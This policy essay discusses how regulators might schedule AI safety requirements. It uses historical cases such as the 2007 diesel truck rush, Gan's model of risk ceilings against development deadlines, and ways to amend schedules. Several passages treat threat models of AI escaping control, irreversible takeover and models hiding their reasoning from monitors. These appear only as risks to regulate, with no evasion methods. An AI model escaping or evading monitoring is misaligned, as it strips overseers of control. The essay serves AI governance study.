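In 2001 EPA announced limits for heavy diesel engines, starting with the 2007 model year, that cut soot by 90 percent and nitrogen oxides by 92 percent. EPA expected the new equipment to add $3,230 to the price of a truck, while manufacturers and industry analysts predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000. A haulage company that bought just before the deadline could avoid the extra cost and get a familiar engine.

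Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, looked for such a rush in monthly sales of the heaviest trucks from 1991 to 2015. They estimated how many trucks companies would normally have bought, given the oil price, the size of the economy and the season, and compared this with actual sales. In the seven months before the date they used, sales were about 4,000 to 4,500 a month higher than expected, against a long-run monthly average of roughly 14,400. In the seven months after, sales were lower than expected by a similar amount. Buyers brought forward some 28,000 to 31,000 purchases.

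The study's monthly figures are hard to trust, however, because it treats July 2007 as the start of the rule, while the trade press put the dividing line at the new year. In March, Smith and Lockridge (2007) wrote in *2007 Truck Market* that many buyers had already moved their purchases from 2007 into 2006. Sales in May were 51 percent below the year before, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, yet the study counts May as part of the rush.

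Other estimates of the rush vary widely. Analysts quoted by Smith and Lockridge put it at around 55,000 trucks. The dealers' association NADA cites a survey that found 104,077 extra purchases in 2005 and 2006, followed by a drop of 149,272 in the next two years. The recession probably caused part of that drop. The consultancy ERM (2022), which compared heavy trucks with other vehicles, found that production and sales figures generally did not support the idea of a rush.

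There is similar disagreement about an earlier deadline in October 2002. Lam and Bausell (2007), in *Strategic Behaviors Toward Environmental Regulation*, found that production rose by 20 to 23 percent in the six months before that deadline. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found no comparable effect in 1998, 2002 or 2010. They suggest that 2007 was different because the equipment cost more and was unfamiliar to truckers. Reports from people in the trade at the time make a rush in 2007 likely, but I would not put a number on it.

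A rush to buy trucks before a standard takes effect doesn't necessarily cancel the standard's benefit. The early purchases add trucks to the market, freight prices fall, and companies scrap their oldest and dirtiest trucks sooner. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins conclude that the rush could raise or lower pollution overall. They recommend phasing in a standard or rewarding early compliance, so that truck prices never jump on a single day.

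### What a rush would look like in AI training

The equivalent in AI would be to start a large pretraining run just before a stricter step applied to new runs. Suppose a developer needs an approved safety case to begin a run from 1 July 2028. A company has a run planned for September and expects the safety case to cost $80 million, including delays. It could start in June instead by taking chips from customers, at a cost of $50 million. It would save $30 million by rushing, and its competitors would be making the same calculation.

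A truck bought in 2006 could haul freight for years under the old standard. A base model pretrained in June 2028 might stay in use as long, since OpenAI seems to have improved its models up to GPT-5.2 mainly through later training. If the rule depended only on when pretraining began, a company could build several generations of products on one exempt base model without making a safety case.

The rush would be worse than with trucks in two respects. Scrapping old trucks early offsets some of the harm because they are usually the dirtiest, but the newest AI model is usually the most dangerous, so retiring its predecessor offsets very little. A company also needs only one exempt model, because it can copy the weights for every customer. On the other hand, a developer can't expand production the way a truck factory can by adding shifts. It has a fixed number of chips and could probably bring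 forward only one or two of its largest runs.

The slump after the deadline would also mean that reviewers learned their job more slowly. If every leading company started its big run in June, reviewers would have few safety cases to read in the autumn.

A rule-maker can prevent most of this by applying the requirement to any training or use of a model after the date, regardless of when its pretraining began. Smaller steps would also help, since each would give developers less to avoid. Capability thresholds remove the incentive altogether, because a developer gains nothing by reaching the threshold in June instead of September.

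Requirements that pay for themselves also cause less of a rush beforehand. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins didn't expect a rush to buy trucks before later fuel-efficiency rules, since buyers would save more on fuel than they paid for the equipment. A developer might likewise have little reason to avoid security measures that also protect its trade secrets.

### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Could people measure the harm? | Was a substitute in sight? | Who could change the schedule? | How long was a product cycle? |
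|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act | Yes, in grams per mile | Yes, converters | EPA for one year, then Congress | New models every year, several years between redesigns |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes, in tonnes of each chemical | Yes for spray cans, and soon for other uses | The member countries together | From months for a spray can to many years for a refrigerator |
| California mandate | Yes, as a share of sales without exhaust | No affordable battery | The state board alone | As for other cars |
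| Fuel economy | Yes, in miles per gallon | Yes, smaller and more efficient cars | The Transportation Department, unless Congress stopped it | As for other cars |
| 2007 trucks | Yes, per unit of engine work | Yes, but unfamiliar to buyers | EPA or Congress | New models every year, many years of use |

All five cases had a measurement that both sides could use, yet the schedule stalled or collapsed in two of them, so good measurement evidently doesn't prevent lock-in. None of the cases shows what happens when people can't measure the harm well, as is the case in AI. A well-defined measure doesn't guarantee honest compliance either. According to GAO, which investigates for Congress, EPA found in 1998 that some diesel engine makers were violating their limits.

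The clearest difference between California's mandate and the others is the availability of a substitute. This also seems to explain whether schedules were tightened or relaxed better than the formal rules do. The members of the Montreal Protocol and the California board both had broad power to revise their schedules. The treaty's members tightened theirs once companies had found replacements, while the board relaxed its own when batteries fell short of expectations. The pattern is worth taking seriously, but it rests on only five cases, none chosen at random, so it may not hold generally.

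AI differs most in the length of its product cycles. The delay in the hydrocarbon limit lasted five years, or five model years of cars. A developer that trains a new model every four months would go through fifteen generations in that time and five in twenty months, so a schedule with the same number of product cycles as the 1970 Act would have to run about three times as fast. The rule-maker would have twenty months to hold the hearings, go through the court case and write the interim limits.

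### Which lessons carry over

The lesson of California's experience in 1964 applies well to AI. A rule-maker that wants to know whether a safeguard is feasible should also ask people who would like to sell it. Suppliers have their own bias. One converter manufacturer told EPA that its device met the 1975 limits for 25,000 miles, Ford replied that the test had used fuel and oil that drivers wouldn't be able to buy, and EPA had to hear both. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* studies the suspension hearings as a way for regulators to produce knowledge for themselves and others. AI regulators could hold similar hearings before each step, though an outside supplier of monitoring software would need access to the developers' models to prove that its product worked.

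Another lesson from the fuel-economy case applies regardless of the technology. If a schedule for AI ends at some level of capability, its last requirement will apply to every later model unless someone overcomes opposition to changing it. The schedule should therefore keep raising requirements by default after the last specified step.

Ruckelshaus's partial introduction applies less well to AI training. When a tenth of new cars were much cleaner, the country got roughly a tenth of the benefit. A developer could try a new monitoring system on a tenth of its training runs and learn a lot about operating it. But if the danger is that one model escapes or helps someone build a weapon, protecting a tenth of the runs may barely reduce that danger, especially if the developer picks the least capable models for the trial.

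For the same reason, missing a deadline is riskier for AI than it was for cars. Each year the car standards were delayed put another year's worth of dirtier cars on the roads, but carmakers could still meet the target later. Missing a deadline for containing a very capable model might cause no harm, or it might cause harm that nobody can undo.

How far to trust a distant date depends on the safeguard. Protecting model weights is more like replacing CFCs, because companies already know many of the methods. A standards body could set demanding dates for it and expect to tighten them. Building monitors that work even when a model hides its reasoning is more like improving electric car batteries in 1990. If a standards body announces that it will require such monitors in 2029, developers may reasonably guess that it will relax the requirement, as California did.

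## Promising dates or promising a level of risk

Suppose a standards body announces in 2027 that developers may train a more dangerous class of model from 2029, and that monitors will keep the risk low by then. If the monitors aren't ready in 2029, the body has to break one of its promises, either by letting training go ahead at a higher risk or by making developers wait. Any schedule for future models involves this choice, because nobody knows how fast safety research will progress.

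Fixed dates let developers plan, but they leave the public with whatever risk remains when those dates arrive. A fixed ceiling on risk protects the public better if someone can measure the risk, but developers can't tell whether they will wait three months or three years.

### Weitzman's prices and quantities

Economists have studied a similar choice in pollution control, where a regulator can either tax pollution or order a factory to cut it by a set amount. Suppose the cost in dollars of removing one more tonne of soot equals the number of tonnes the factory has already removed, plus or minus $2. Under a tax of $8 a tonne, the factory removes 6 tonnes if its costs turn out high and 10 if they turn out low. Under an order to remove 8 tonnes, it removes 8, but the last tonne costs either $10 or $6. Pizer (1997) explains in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* that the tax fixes the marginal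 cost and leaves the amount of compliance uncertain, while the order does the reverse.

Neither is likely to give the best result once the costs are known. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out which comes closer on average. The expected advantage of the tax is roughly

Δ = σ² × (*B*″ + *C*″) / (2 × *C*″²)

where σ² is the variance of the marginal cost, *C*″ is how fast that cost rises with each tonne, and *B*″, a negative number, is how fast the benefit of another tonne changes. In the soot example σ² is 4 and *C*″ is 1. If the benefit of each extra tonne falls by only 25 cents, the tax is better by $1.50 on average. If it falls by $4, the order is better by $6. Weitzman's extreme case is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Too few would be a disaster and extra ones would be useless, so it makes sense to order the flights and not merely offer a price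 for them.

A risk ceiling resembles the order, because it fixes how much protection the public gets. A limit on delay loosely resembles the tax, but it caps the total delay rather than the delay added by the last bit of safety. The expected harm from a catastrophe is proportional to its probability, so going from 10 to 11 percent is as bad as going from 30 to 31. The harm from delay, however, may jump when a less careful rival takes the lead. On these assumptions, Weitzman's rule favours limiting the delay. Someone who thinks that no government may impose more than a certain risk on the public would put the jump at that level of risk, and would therefore fix the risk instead.

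Hill (2024), in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*, points out that Weitzman's result assumes the regulator can assign probabilities to the possible costs and damages. But nobody has a well-founded probability distribution for how much a month of AI safety research reduces the danger.

### The AI Futures Project's four options

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit that in July 2026 proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In August it published AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative ideas that its staff had worked out in about a week. It offers the government four options and suggests starting with the simplest:

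| Option | Example setting | What a developer knows in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause on improving frontier models | All computing power goes to serving customers | That it must stop, and for how long if the government fixes the length |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | How much is left for capability research |
| Lag on models used for AI research | A model may help with research nine months after its training ends | When each model can start |
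| Cap on risk | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | The permitted risk, but not how long it will take to get below it |

The Project would use either the compute shares or the lag, not both. Its nine-month lag works like Amodei's waiting period but is three times as long as the 90-day maximum in his initial range.

Companies would have to publish the research they do with the safety share of their computing power, because an inspector would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. A company that used the share to make its models more capable would pay the whole cost and then have to share the results with its competitors. However, a company may keep its newest methods out of published experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant to its real models. The Project would therefore start with a share of about 5 percent, allow some secrets, and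 raise the share once the arrangement worked.

The Project thinks a risk cap would be ideal if outside assessors could run it well. Fixed compute shares gain most of their extra time while models are still weak, but the Project would rather have that time later, when models are more dangerous and better at helping with safety research. A cap also rewards a company for choosing a safer design, which a compute share does not. But the Project concedes that companies would press the assessors for low risk estimates, and that a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked.

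The 1 percent comes from a worked example. The Project supposes that full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that a risk-based regime could cut this to about 40 percent without losing the lead over China. It then divides the risk among three companies. The 40 percent comes to about 1 percent per company per month over the 18 months that full-speed development would take, but 0.6 percent over 30 months, which includes a year's delay. The Project calls its limit "enormously high" and compares it with the American aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

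### How Gan models the choice

In the November preprint *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on risk and a limit on delay. Li Gan, the sole author, is an economist at Texas A&M University. He says he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code, and that he checked all of its output.

In the model, a company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent, and the total doubles every six months. At this speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Better models speed up the research, so the company makes the second half of this progress in the last three months.

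Safety research adds to the knowledge that makes every later model safer. A month of research using the usual 5 percent of the company's computing power removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. Additional computing power helps less and less. If the company put all of its computing power into safety research, 20 times the usual share, its safety knowledge would grow only 2.74 times as fast.

The danger is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and Gan divides it into two parts. State hazard is the danger of keeping a model of a given capability in use for another month. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model, and depends on the size of the improvement but not its speed. A company that develops more slowly without learning anything therefore faces the same step hazard and more state hazard. The total hazard per month is

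λ = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × *e*^(−*S*)

where *h* is the state hazard, *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability, *v* is the capability gained per month and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard. If the monthly hazards add up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), so a 75 percent chance corresponds to an *H* of 1.39.

### Whether a regulator can keep both promises

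Gan's ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 0.016 each. His deadline allows each stage of development to arrive at most 12 months late. He takes the 12 months from the AI Futures Project, which puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because China relies partly on copying them.

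The calculation runs as follows:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Safety research therefore has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
3. If the company puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.
4. The company has 30 months: 18 at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay.

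The work fits only if safety research is productive enough. At 0.57 times the productivity Gan assumes, the 17.2 months of work becomes 30, and at any lower productivity no rule can keep both promises. To keep both, a month of research at the usual share would have to remove at least 4.8 percent of later danger. Gan assumes it removes 8.3 percent.

This minimum is optimistic, because a company that spends all 30 months on safety research never builds the model. Gan therefore looks for a policy that leaves room for both safety research and development, and calls it "learn-then-replay". For 12 months the company stops improving its models and puts everything into safety research. It then follows its original 18-month development schedule, with every stage exactly a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled during the pause, development takes 12.5 percent of it instead of 50, and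 the other 87.5 percent goes to safety research.

The company can keep both promises with learn-then-replay if productivity is at least 0.69 of Gan's starting value. It needs slightly more safety knowledge than in the minimum calculation because it must also cover the step hazard of the final improvement. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of that value, Gan can neither find a policy that works nor rule one out.

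At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. This comparison understates the gain, because the 75 percent assumes the higher starting productivity. At half that starting productivity, the chance at full speed would be 94 percent, so at 0.69 it lies between 75 and 94 percent.

Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service, even though they get nothing for the first 30 months. The percentage is low because Gan expects later services to be far more valuable. At full speed, the first five years are worth almost 14 times as much as the first two. If a regulator had enough evidence to rule out any productivity below the starting value, 7.5 months of initial safety work would be enough, and the loss would fall to 4.1 percent.

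### When safety research disappoints

Gan also compares rules that fix compute shares, at 25 percent for safety and 7.7 percent for capability research, with a simple version of the ceiling. Under this ceiling, a company runs at full speed until it reaches the permitted hazard, then slows just enough to stay there and moves the freed research capacity into safety. He sets both rules to cause a year's delay at the starting productivity, then lowers productivity while rescaling the danger so that full speed always carries a 75 percent risk.

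| Productivity of safety research | Delay with fixed shares | Risk with fixed shares | Delay with the ceiling | Risk with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 12 months | 16% | 12 months | 65% |
| Half | 12 months | 40% | 25 months | 82% |
| A quarter | 12 months | 60% | 52 months | 95% |

A developer under fixed shares knows its dates whatever the researchers discover. Under the ceiling, it might wait one year or more than four, depending on what they find.

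The risks are more surprising, because the rule that limits risk leaves more of it in every row. The ceiling applies to each month separately. At the starting productivity, the company runs at full speed for about 13 months and then spends 17 at the ceiling, and those 17 months alone add 0.83 to the total hazard. It does little extra safety research until the danger is already high, whereas fixed shares make it start at once. A constant hazard at the ceiling for all 30 months would give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe without breaking the rule in any month. A schedule based on a promised level of risk should therefore cap the total over the whole period, with any monthly limit as an addition.

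These results count against the AI Futures Project's view that slowing down late is better, but they depend on how safety research develops. If safety research became three times as productive as models improved, the risk would be 10 percent under the simple ceiling and 12 percent under fixed shares. If the computing part of safety research sped up as the company's computing power grew, the risks would be 1 and 4 percent. The Project expects capable models to help a great deal with safety work, and if it is right, it is reasonable to prefer slowing down late.

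How companies use a pause matters even more in the model. A year's pause in which all computing power goes to customers cuts the risk by 12 percentage points at best. If the computing power freed from capability research goes to safety research, the pause cuts it by 55. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, which defends the AI Futures Project's plan for an international slowdown, likewise ranks safety effort above extra time. If safety research achieved nothing, fixed shares would raise the risk from 75 to 80 percent, because companies would spend longer with each dangerous model. The lag on research models would raise it to 92 percent.

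### How much depends on guesses

Gan says openly that his magnitudes are judgments, not estimates. The most important is the starting productivity of safety research. He calculates it from the Project's guess that a risk-based regime would cut the danger from 75 to 40 percent, treating the regime as a 12-month pause at the beginning. If the Project had guessed a cut to only 60 percent, the same method would give less than half that productivity. Meeting the same ceiling would then take more than 31 months of safety work, so no rule could keep both promises.

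Other assumptions also change the thresholds. In this table, starting productivity is 1 in every version of the model. The rows marked with an asterisk apply Gan's formulas to settings he doesn't report.

| Scenario | Minimum for any rule | Enough for learn-then-replay |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's main scenario | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Ceiling of exactly 1% per company per month* | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Six months of permitted delay* | 0.72 | 0.91 |
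| Full-speed development takes 36 months | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Half of safety knowledge stops working as models improve | 0.49 | 1.07 |

Learn-then-replay is the policy weakened most when lessons from one model stop applying to stronger ones. It assumes that everything the company learns in a year of studying its weakest model also protects its strongest one. Pachocki already expects chain-of-thought monitoring to need a successor, which suggests that some safety methods will not last until the strongest model.

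Gan gets the same thresholds, 0.57 and 0.69, when the full-speed risk is changed from 75 percent to 25, 10 or 5 percent and the ceiling is lowered in proportion. A reader who finds 75 percent absurdly high can therefore still use the argument, but only if they want a much stricter ceiling.

The model represents the rival only as a number, so the rival can't speed up when it sees the leader stop, copy the leader's safety work, or agree to slow down too. Gan cites companion papers on races between companies and agreements between countries, but the 12 months are fixed in this one. Computing power also keeps doubling under every rule. Under learn-then-replay, it would grow 32-fold over 30 months without service to customers, and it is hard to see who would pay for the chips.

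The risk figures also look optimistic compared with the views of the people who supplied the inputs. At the starting productivity, learn-then-replay leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe after a one-year delay. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even under the project's international plan, which slows AI for far longer. He may be counting other kinds of catastrophe as well, but the gap is a good reason not to treat either the 2 percent or the 8 percent figure as a forecast.

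### Writing the schedule anyway

Gan's reasoning is more useful than his percentages. If meeting a strict risk ceiling requires a certain amount of safety knowledge, and nobody knows how fast researchers can produce it, a regulator can't honestly guarantee both the ceiling and a date without evidence that safety research is productive enough to meet both. Nobody has yet measured that productivity by how much danger the research removes.

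A schedule can at least settle in advance whether the date or the risk limit will change if both can't be met. Weitzman thought the ideal instruction would be a "contingency message" that specified what producers should do in every possible situation. He considered it impractical because it would be expensive to write, hard to understand, and dependent on facts that only the producer might know. A schedule could use a crude version with two or three cases. For example, a step might begin in January 2029 if outside assessors accept that the total risk is below a stated limit. Otherwise, it would wait for up to a year, after which the government would have to decide openly between more delay and more risk. A developer could plan for both dates, knowing that the limit might still be unmet at the later one.

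The choice can also differ from step to step. In Gan's scenario, the first model's state hazard is only about 0.002 a month, and full-speed development stays below the ceiling for 13 months, so promising dates for those early steps adds little risk. Near the end, the hazard at full speed reaches 1.2 a month, so promising to let development continue on a given day could be disastrous. Fixed dates therefore suit the early steps better, and limits on risk suit the later ones, with dates given only as a range.

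Early steps are also the best place for a minimum share of safety research. When Gan tries ten versions of the safety technology, fixed shares lower the risk in all of them, by between 15 and 71 points, while the simple ceiling raises it in four. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies try a safety share of 5 to 20 percent straight away. Developers can plan for a fixed percentage more easily than for almost any other requirement. The regulator could also use the published results to judge safety research before committing to the later steps, although it still couldn't tell from them how much the danger had fallen, even if many of the papers were good.

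## Changing a schedule, and whether its later steps survive

A legislature can easily announce in 2027 that developers will need an accepted safety case from 2029, but enforcing that will be harder, because somebody will have to stop a company without one. The company's customers will complain, foreign rivals may catch up, and the politicians who promised the requirement may have left office. Economists call the general problem time inconsistency. A plan that is best when a government makes it may no longer be best when the government has to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

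Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the argument in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), using a flood plain as one example. The government would prefer that nobody build there, so it announces that it won't pay for dams. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But everybody knows that once the houses are there, dams will cost less than floods and the government will pay for them, so people build the houses. The government makes a sensible choice at every point and still ends up worse off than if it had been unable to change its mind.

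The same thing can happen with AI safeguards. Suppose five companies each need a $200 million safeguard by January 2029. If they all build it, they spend $1 billion and prevent an expected $30 billion of harm. If none of them builds it, enforcing the rule means a year without new frontier models, which costs the country $50 billion, while waiving the rule costs $30 billion in expected harm, so the government waives it. The companies can predict this in 2027, so they don't build the safeguard. A single company that prepared anyway could make that prediction wrong, because the government could then hold back the other four at a much lower cost.

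The flood plain is simpler than AI in one respect, because the river behaves the same before and after people build. By 2029 researchers will have learned a lot about AI, and some of it may be a good reason to relax the step. Outsiders will then have to judge whether the rule-maker has a good reason or is just unwilling to follow through. One rough test is whether the rule-maker already knew the reason when it announced the step. If it did, the reason is less likely to justify a change.

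### Three promises that gave way

Anthropic's September 2023 policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't keep up with the safety procedures those models needed. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve company policies it compared, including Anthropic's. A new version of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

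Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had rivals, so by the rough test, dropping the pledge looks like a loss of nerve. In its defence, it had hoped that rivals would follow. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff and customers pushes others to adopt it. But by METR's count, most of the other companies had adopted halting conditions, at least on paper, so a lack of imitators can't be why Anthropic dropped the pledge.

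Critics doubt promises that depend on what rivals do. Anthropic, for example, pledged to slow down if every competitor did the same. In June 2026, Tech Trenches described this pledge as one "that never has to be kept", because at least one competitor would always refuse.

*Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, set out in advance an exception that allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

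The reason is somewhat persuasive for misuse, because OpenAI's filters prevent little if a terrorist can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model. It is much weaker for models that might escape, because each additional unprotected model adds another chance of escape. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the conditions hold, so a competitor can't tell how much of the framework OpenAI would keep if another company released a model carelessly.

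The European Union postponed two steps of its AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act had set 2 August 2026 as the start of most duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. An amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the earlier deadline. The European Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. Digital rights groups responded that the EU was rolling back protections it had promised.

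Unfinished standards are a better reason for delay than competition, because companies can't easily follow a standard that nobody has written. But if a rule-maker may postpone a step whenever its own preparations run late, it can easily avoid any step. The delay also rewarded companies that stopped preparing when the Commission proposed it in November 2025. They saved money, while companies that finished on time paid for the work sixteen months before they had to. These duties concern uses of AI, not frontier training runs, but legislators would face the same temptation with a training-run schedule based on dates.

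### Steps that survived

Other steps survived, and some rules were tightened. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 before it was certain they were required, and in August 2026 OpenAI stopped Astra work that fell short of its new security standard. The European amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. Outside AI, governments tightened the Montreal Protocol within three years of adopting it.

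In the two company cases, the developer could meet the requirement within months and then carry on, whereas Anthropic's pledge to pause might have stopped the company for an unknown length of time. A step is probably more likely to survive if companies can see how to satisfy it, as they could with the CFC requirements but not with the electric car ones. The attack on Hugging Face also helped, since it had just shown OpenAI what weak containment could lead to.

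Companies have also stopped work without a binding promise. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed pretraining, so it evidently still pauses, but competitors and governments can no longer count on it to do so. Anthropic may make firmer promises again. Amodei hopes to formalise its voluntary steps over time, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company planned in its October roadmap to have a policy framework on the speed of AI development by that January date.

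A later step in legislation is less likely to survive if companies get what they want before it applies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes the framework OpenAI proposed in mid-2026 on similar grounds. The framework specified preemption of state laws far more fully than the thresholds, measurement methods and assessors on which the rest depended, and left policymakers to develop much of what was missing. If Congress enacted the preemption first, the companies would have little reason to help finish the rest. Congress could instead let each part of the preemption take effect only when the matching safety requirement does.

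### Six rules for changing a schedule

A rule-maker can decide in 2027 who may change a later step and how, though it can't guarantee that the step will survive. All twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for updates of some kind.

With fixed review dates, the rule-maker changes requirements only at set times, such as every 1 January. Developers can plan with confidence between reviews, and everybody knows when to bring evidence, but mistakes last longer. If reviews are a year apart and each change needs six months' notice, a fault that researchers discover at a random time stays in force for another twelve months on average, and for eighteen at worst. A developer with a four-month cycle would train three generations of models in twelve months.

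A one-way ratchet lets the rule-maker tighten requirements but not loosen them. Developers then know the minimum they will have to do, though not the maximum. An enforceable ratchet would have blocked all three changes by Anthropic, OpenAI and the EU. But a company that writes a ratchet into its own policy can repeal it.

Ratchets preserve useless requirements as well as good ones, and they can discourage a rule-maker from trying new ones. Suppose a new test costs developers $10 million a year. It is equally likely to prevent $15 million of harm a year or none, and after a year everybody will know which. If the rule-maker can drop a failed test, trying it loses $2.5 million on average in the first year and gains $2.5 million on average in each later year, for an average total gain of $7.5 million over five years. If the test is permanent, the average total is a loss of $12.5 million, so a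 cautious rule-maker never tries it.

A ratchet also suits safeguards much better than limits on capability, because a limit has to rise if development is to continue. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* quotes Altman saying that OpenAI's proposed limits "can increase over time" as people gain confidence in safety measures and become more capable themselves. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, read the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He would be right if each developer judged its own confidence, but a rising limit could hold companies back for a long time if they had to convince an outside body.

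An escape clause triggered by rivals' releases makes a requirement depend on the least careful developer. Suppose three competitors each have an independent 10 percent chance per year of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards. The chance that at least one does so within three years is 61 percent, and with ten competitors it is 96 percent. A developer that has spent $200 million on the safeguard can't be sure that others will still need it. The clause also does little about lock-in, because it depends on what a rival does rather than what researchers learn about the requirement. A narrower version would suspend only the safeguard that the rival's release had made pointless, for six months at a time, after an outside body had checked the facts.

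An agency can amend requirements faster than a legislature can pass a new law. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold and add benchmarks through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council of member governments objects within three months, a period they can extend to six. Developers therefore get some warning, but less than an ordinary law would give. Al Ramiah and colleagues favour this approach and would add a substantial safety margin until capability tests become more precise.

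Giving the decision to an agency can also help with time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott's argument also applies to inflation, since a government that has promised to keep inflation low may be tempted to create jobs by breaking that promise. Many countries have given control of monetary policy to independent central banks. An AI agency would need similar independence from politicians and the companies it oversees. Even then, it might not use its powers. In 2017 an American appeals court held that the EPA had unreasonably delayed action on lead paint and left inadequate standards in place.

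A qualified body can also have the narrower power to extend a period already set by law. Under Amodei's proposal for waiting periods, developers would know the minimum wait but not the maximum. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, that the regulator is the plan's single point of failure and that Amodei doesn't say how to hold its officials accountable. A legislature could meet part of this objection by limiting each extension to 30 days and requiring the regulator to publish its reasons.

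Lengthening a waiting period gives researchers more time to study a model, but extending a compliance deadline, as the EU did, leaves people unprotected for longer. A legislature can limit an agency's deadline extensions to one year and decide on anything longer itself, as in the 1970 Clean Air Act.

A requirement with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it. JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on law and technology, notes that a clear end date can make legislators and the public more willing to support bold measures, and that legislators can set the criteria and the majority needed for renewal. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, criticises many state technology laws for having neither an expiry date nor adequate support for collecting evidence on whether they work. Without such evidence, a debate over renewal would just repeat the original argument.

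An expiry date keeps a bad requirement from staying forever, but it can also end a good one. Opponents only have to block renewal, which is much easier than winning a repeal. A company planning a run for just after the expiry date also has a reason to wait for the renewal vote before it prepares. A rule-maker could avoid both problems by letting only the specific test expire. Until a better test was published, developers would have to convince reviewers by other means that the run was safe enough. Companies would then have a reason to want a good replacement quickly.

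### Two surprises in 2028

The invented schedule has steps at 10²⁷, 10²⁸ and 10²⁹ operations, and only the third requires a safety case. Suppose two facts become known on 1 March 2028.

The first discovery is a model trained with 3 × 10²⁷ operations that can break into well-defended systems without help. The standards body had expected this ability at around 10²⁹, so the developer only has to publish its test results before release. The body now wants a safety case for every new run above 10²⁷. The second discovery is that one of the tests in step 1, a set of biology questions, is pointless because every new model answers all of them correctly. The test takes two weeks and costs $5 million per model.

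The table shows what happens under each of the six rules if it is the only one in the schedule. The dates assume that the body acts as soon as it is allowed to, and that an agency needs a month to draft its amendment.

| Rule for change | When the safety case applies to smaller runs | When the biology test ends |
|---|---|---|
| Review every 1 January, with six months' notice | 1 July 2029 | 1 July 2029 |
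| One-way ratchet, with six months' notice | 1 September 2028 | Never |
| Escape clause for rivals | The clause can't add it, and may free other developers from existing requirements | The clause doesn't help |
| Agency amendment, with three months for objections | 1 July 2028 | 1 July 2028 |
| Power to extend a waiting period | The power can't add it, but can hold back the new model at once | The power doesn't help |
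| Expiry of the whole schedule on 1 January 2030 | Not before renewal | 1 January 2030, unless renewed |

The two errors differ greatly in the harm they could do. If five developers each train three models a year, the useless test costs them $100 million over the sixteen months to July 2029. In that time they could train twenty models without a safety case, any of which might be able to break into a bank or a power station. This is a good reason to let the body tighten a requirement faster than it loosens one. For example, it could have an emergency power to tighten a requirement within 30 days if outside testers confirm a named dangerous ability, and use the ordinary six months for all other changes.

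Fast changes hurt developers that have already committed their chips. The developer with a run of 10²⁸ operations planned for July 2028 has known since 2027 that it needs an outside evaluator, but under the agency rule it gets at most four months to prepare a safety case as well. The body could let the run start on time and require the safety case before reinforcement learning begins. If pretraining takes three months, the developer has until October to prepare the safety case and keeps its place in the data centre. This adds some risk, because an unapproved base model would exist in the meantime and thieves might steal its weights.

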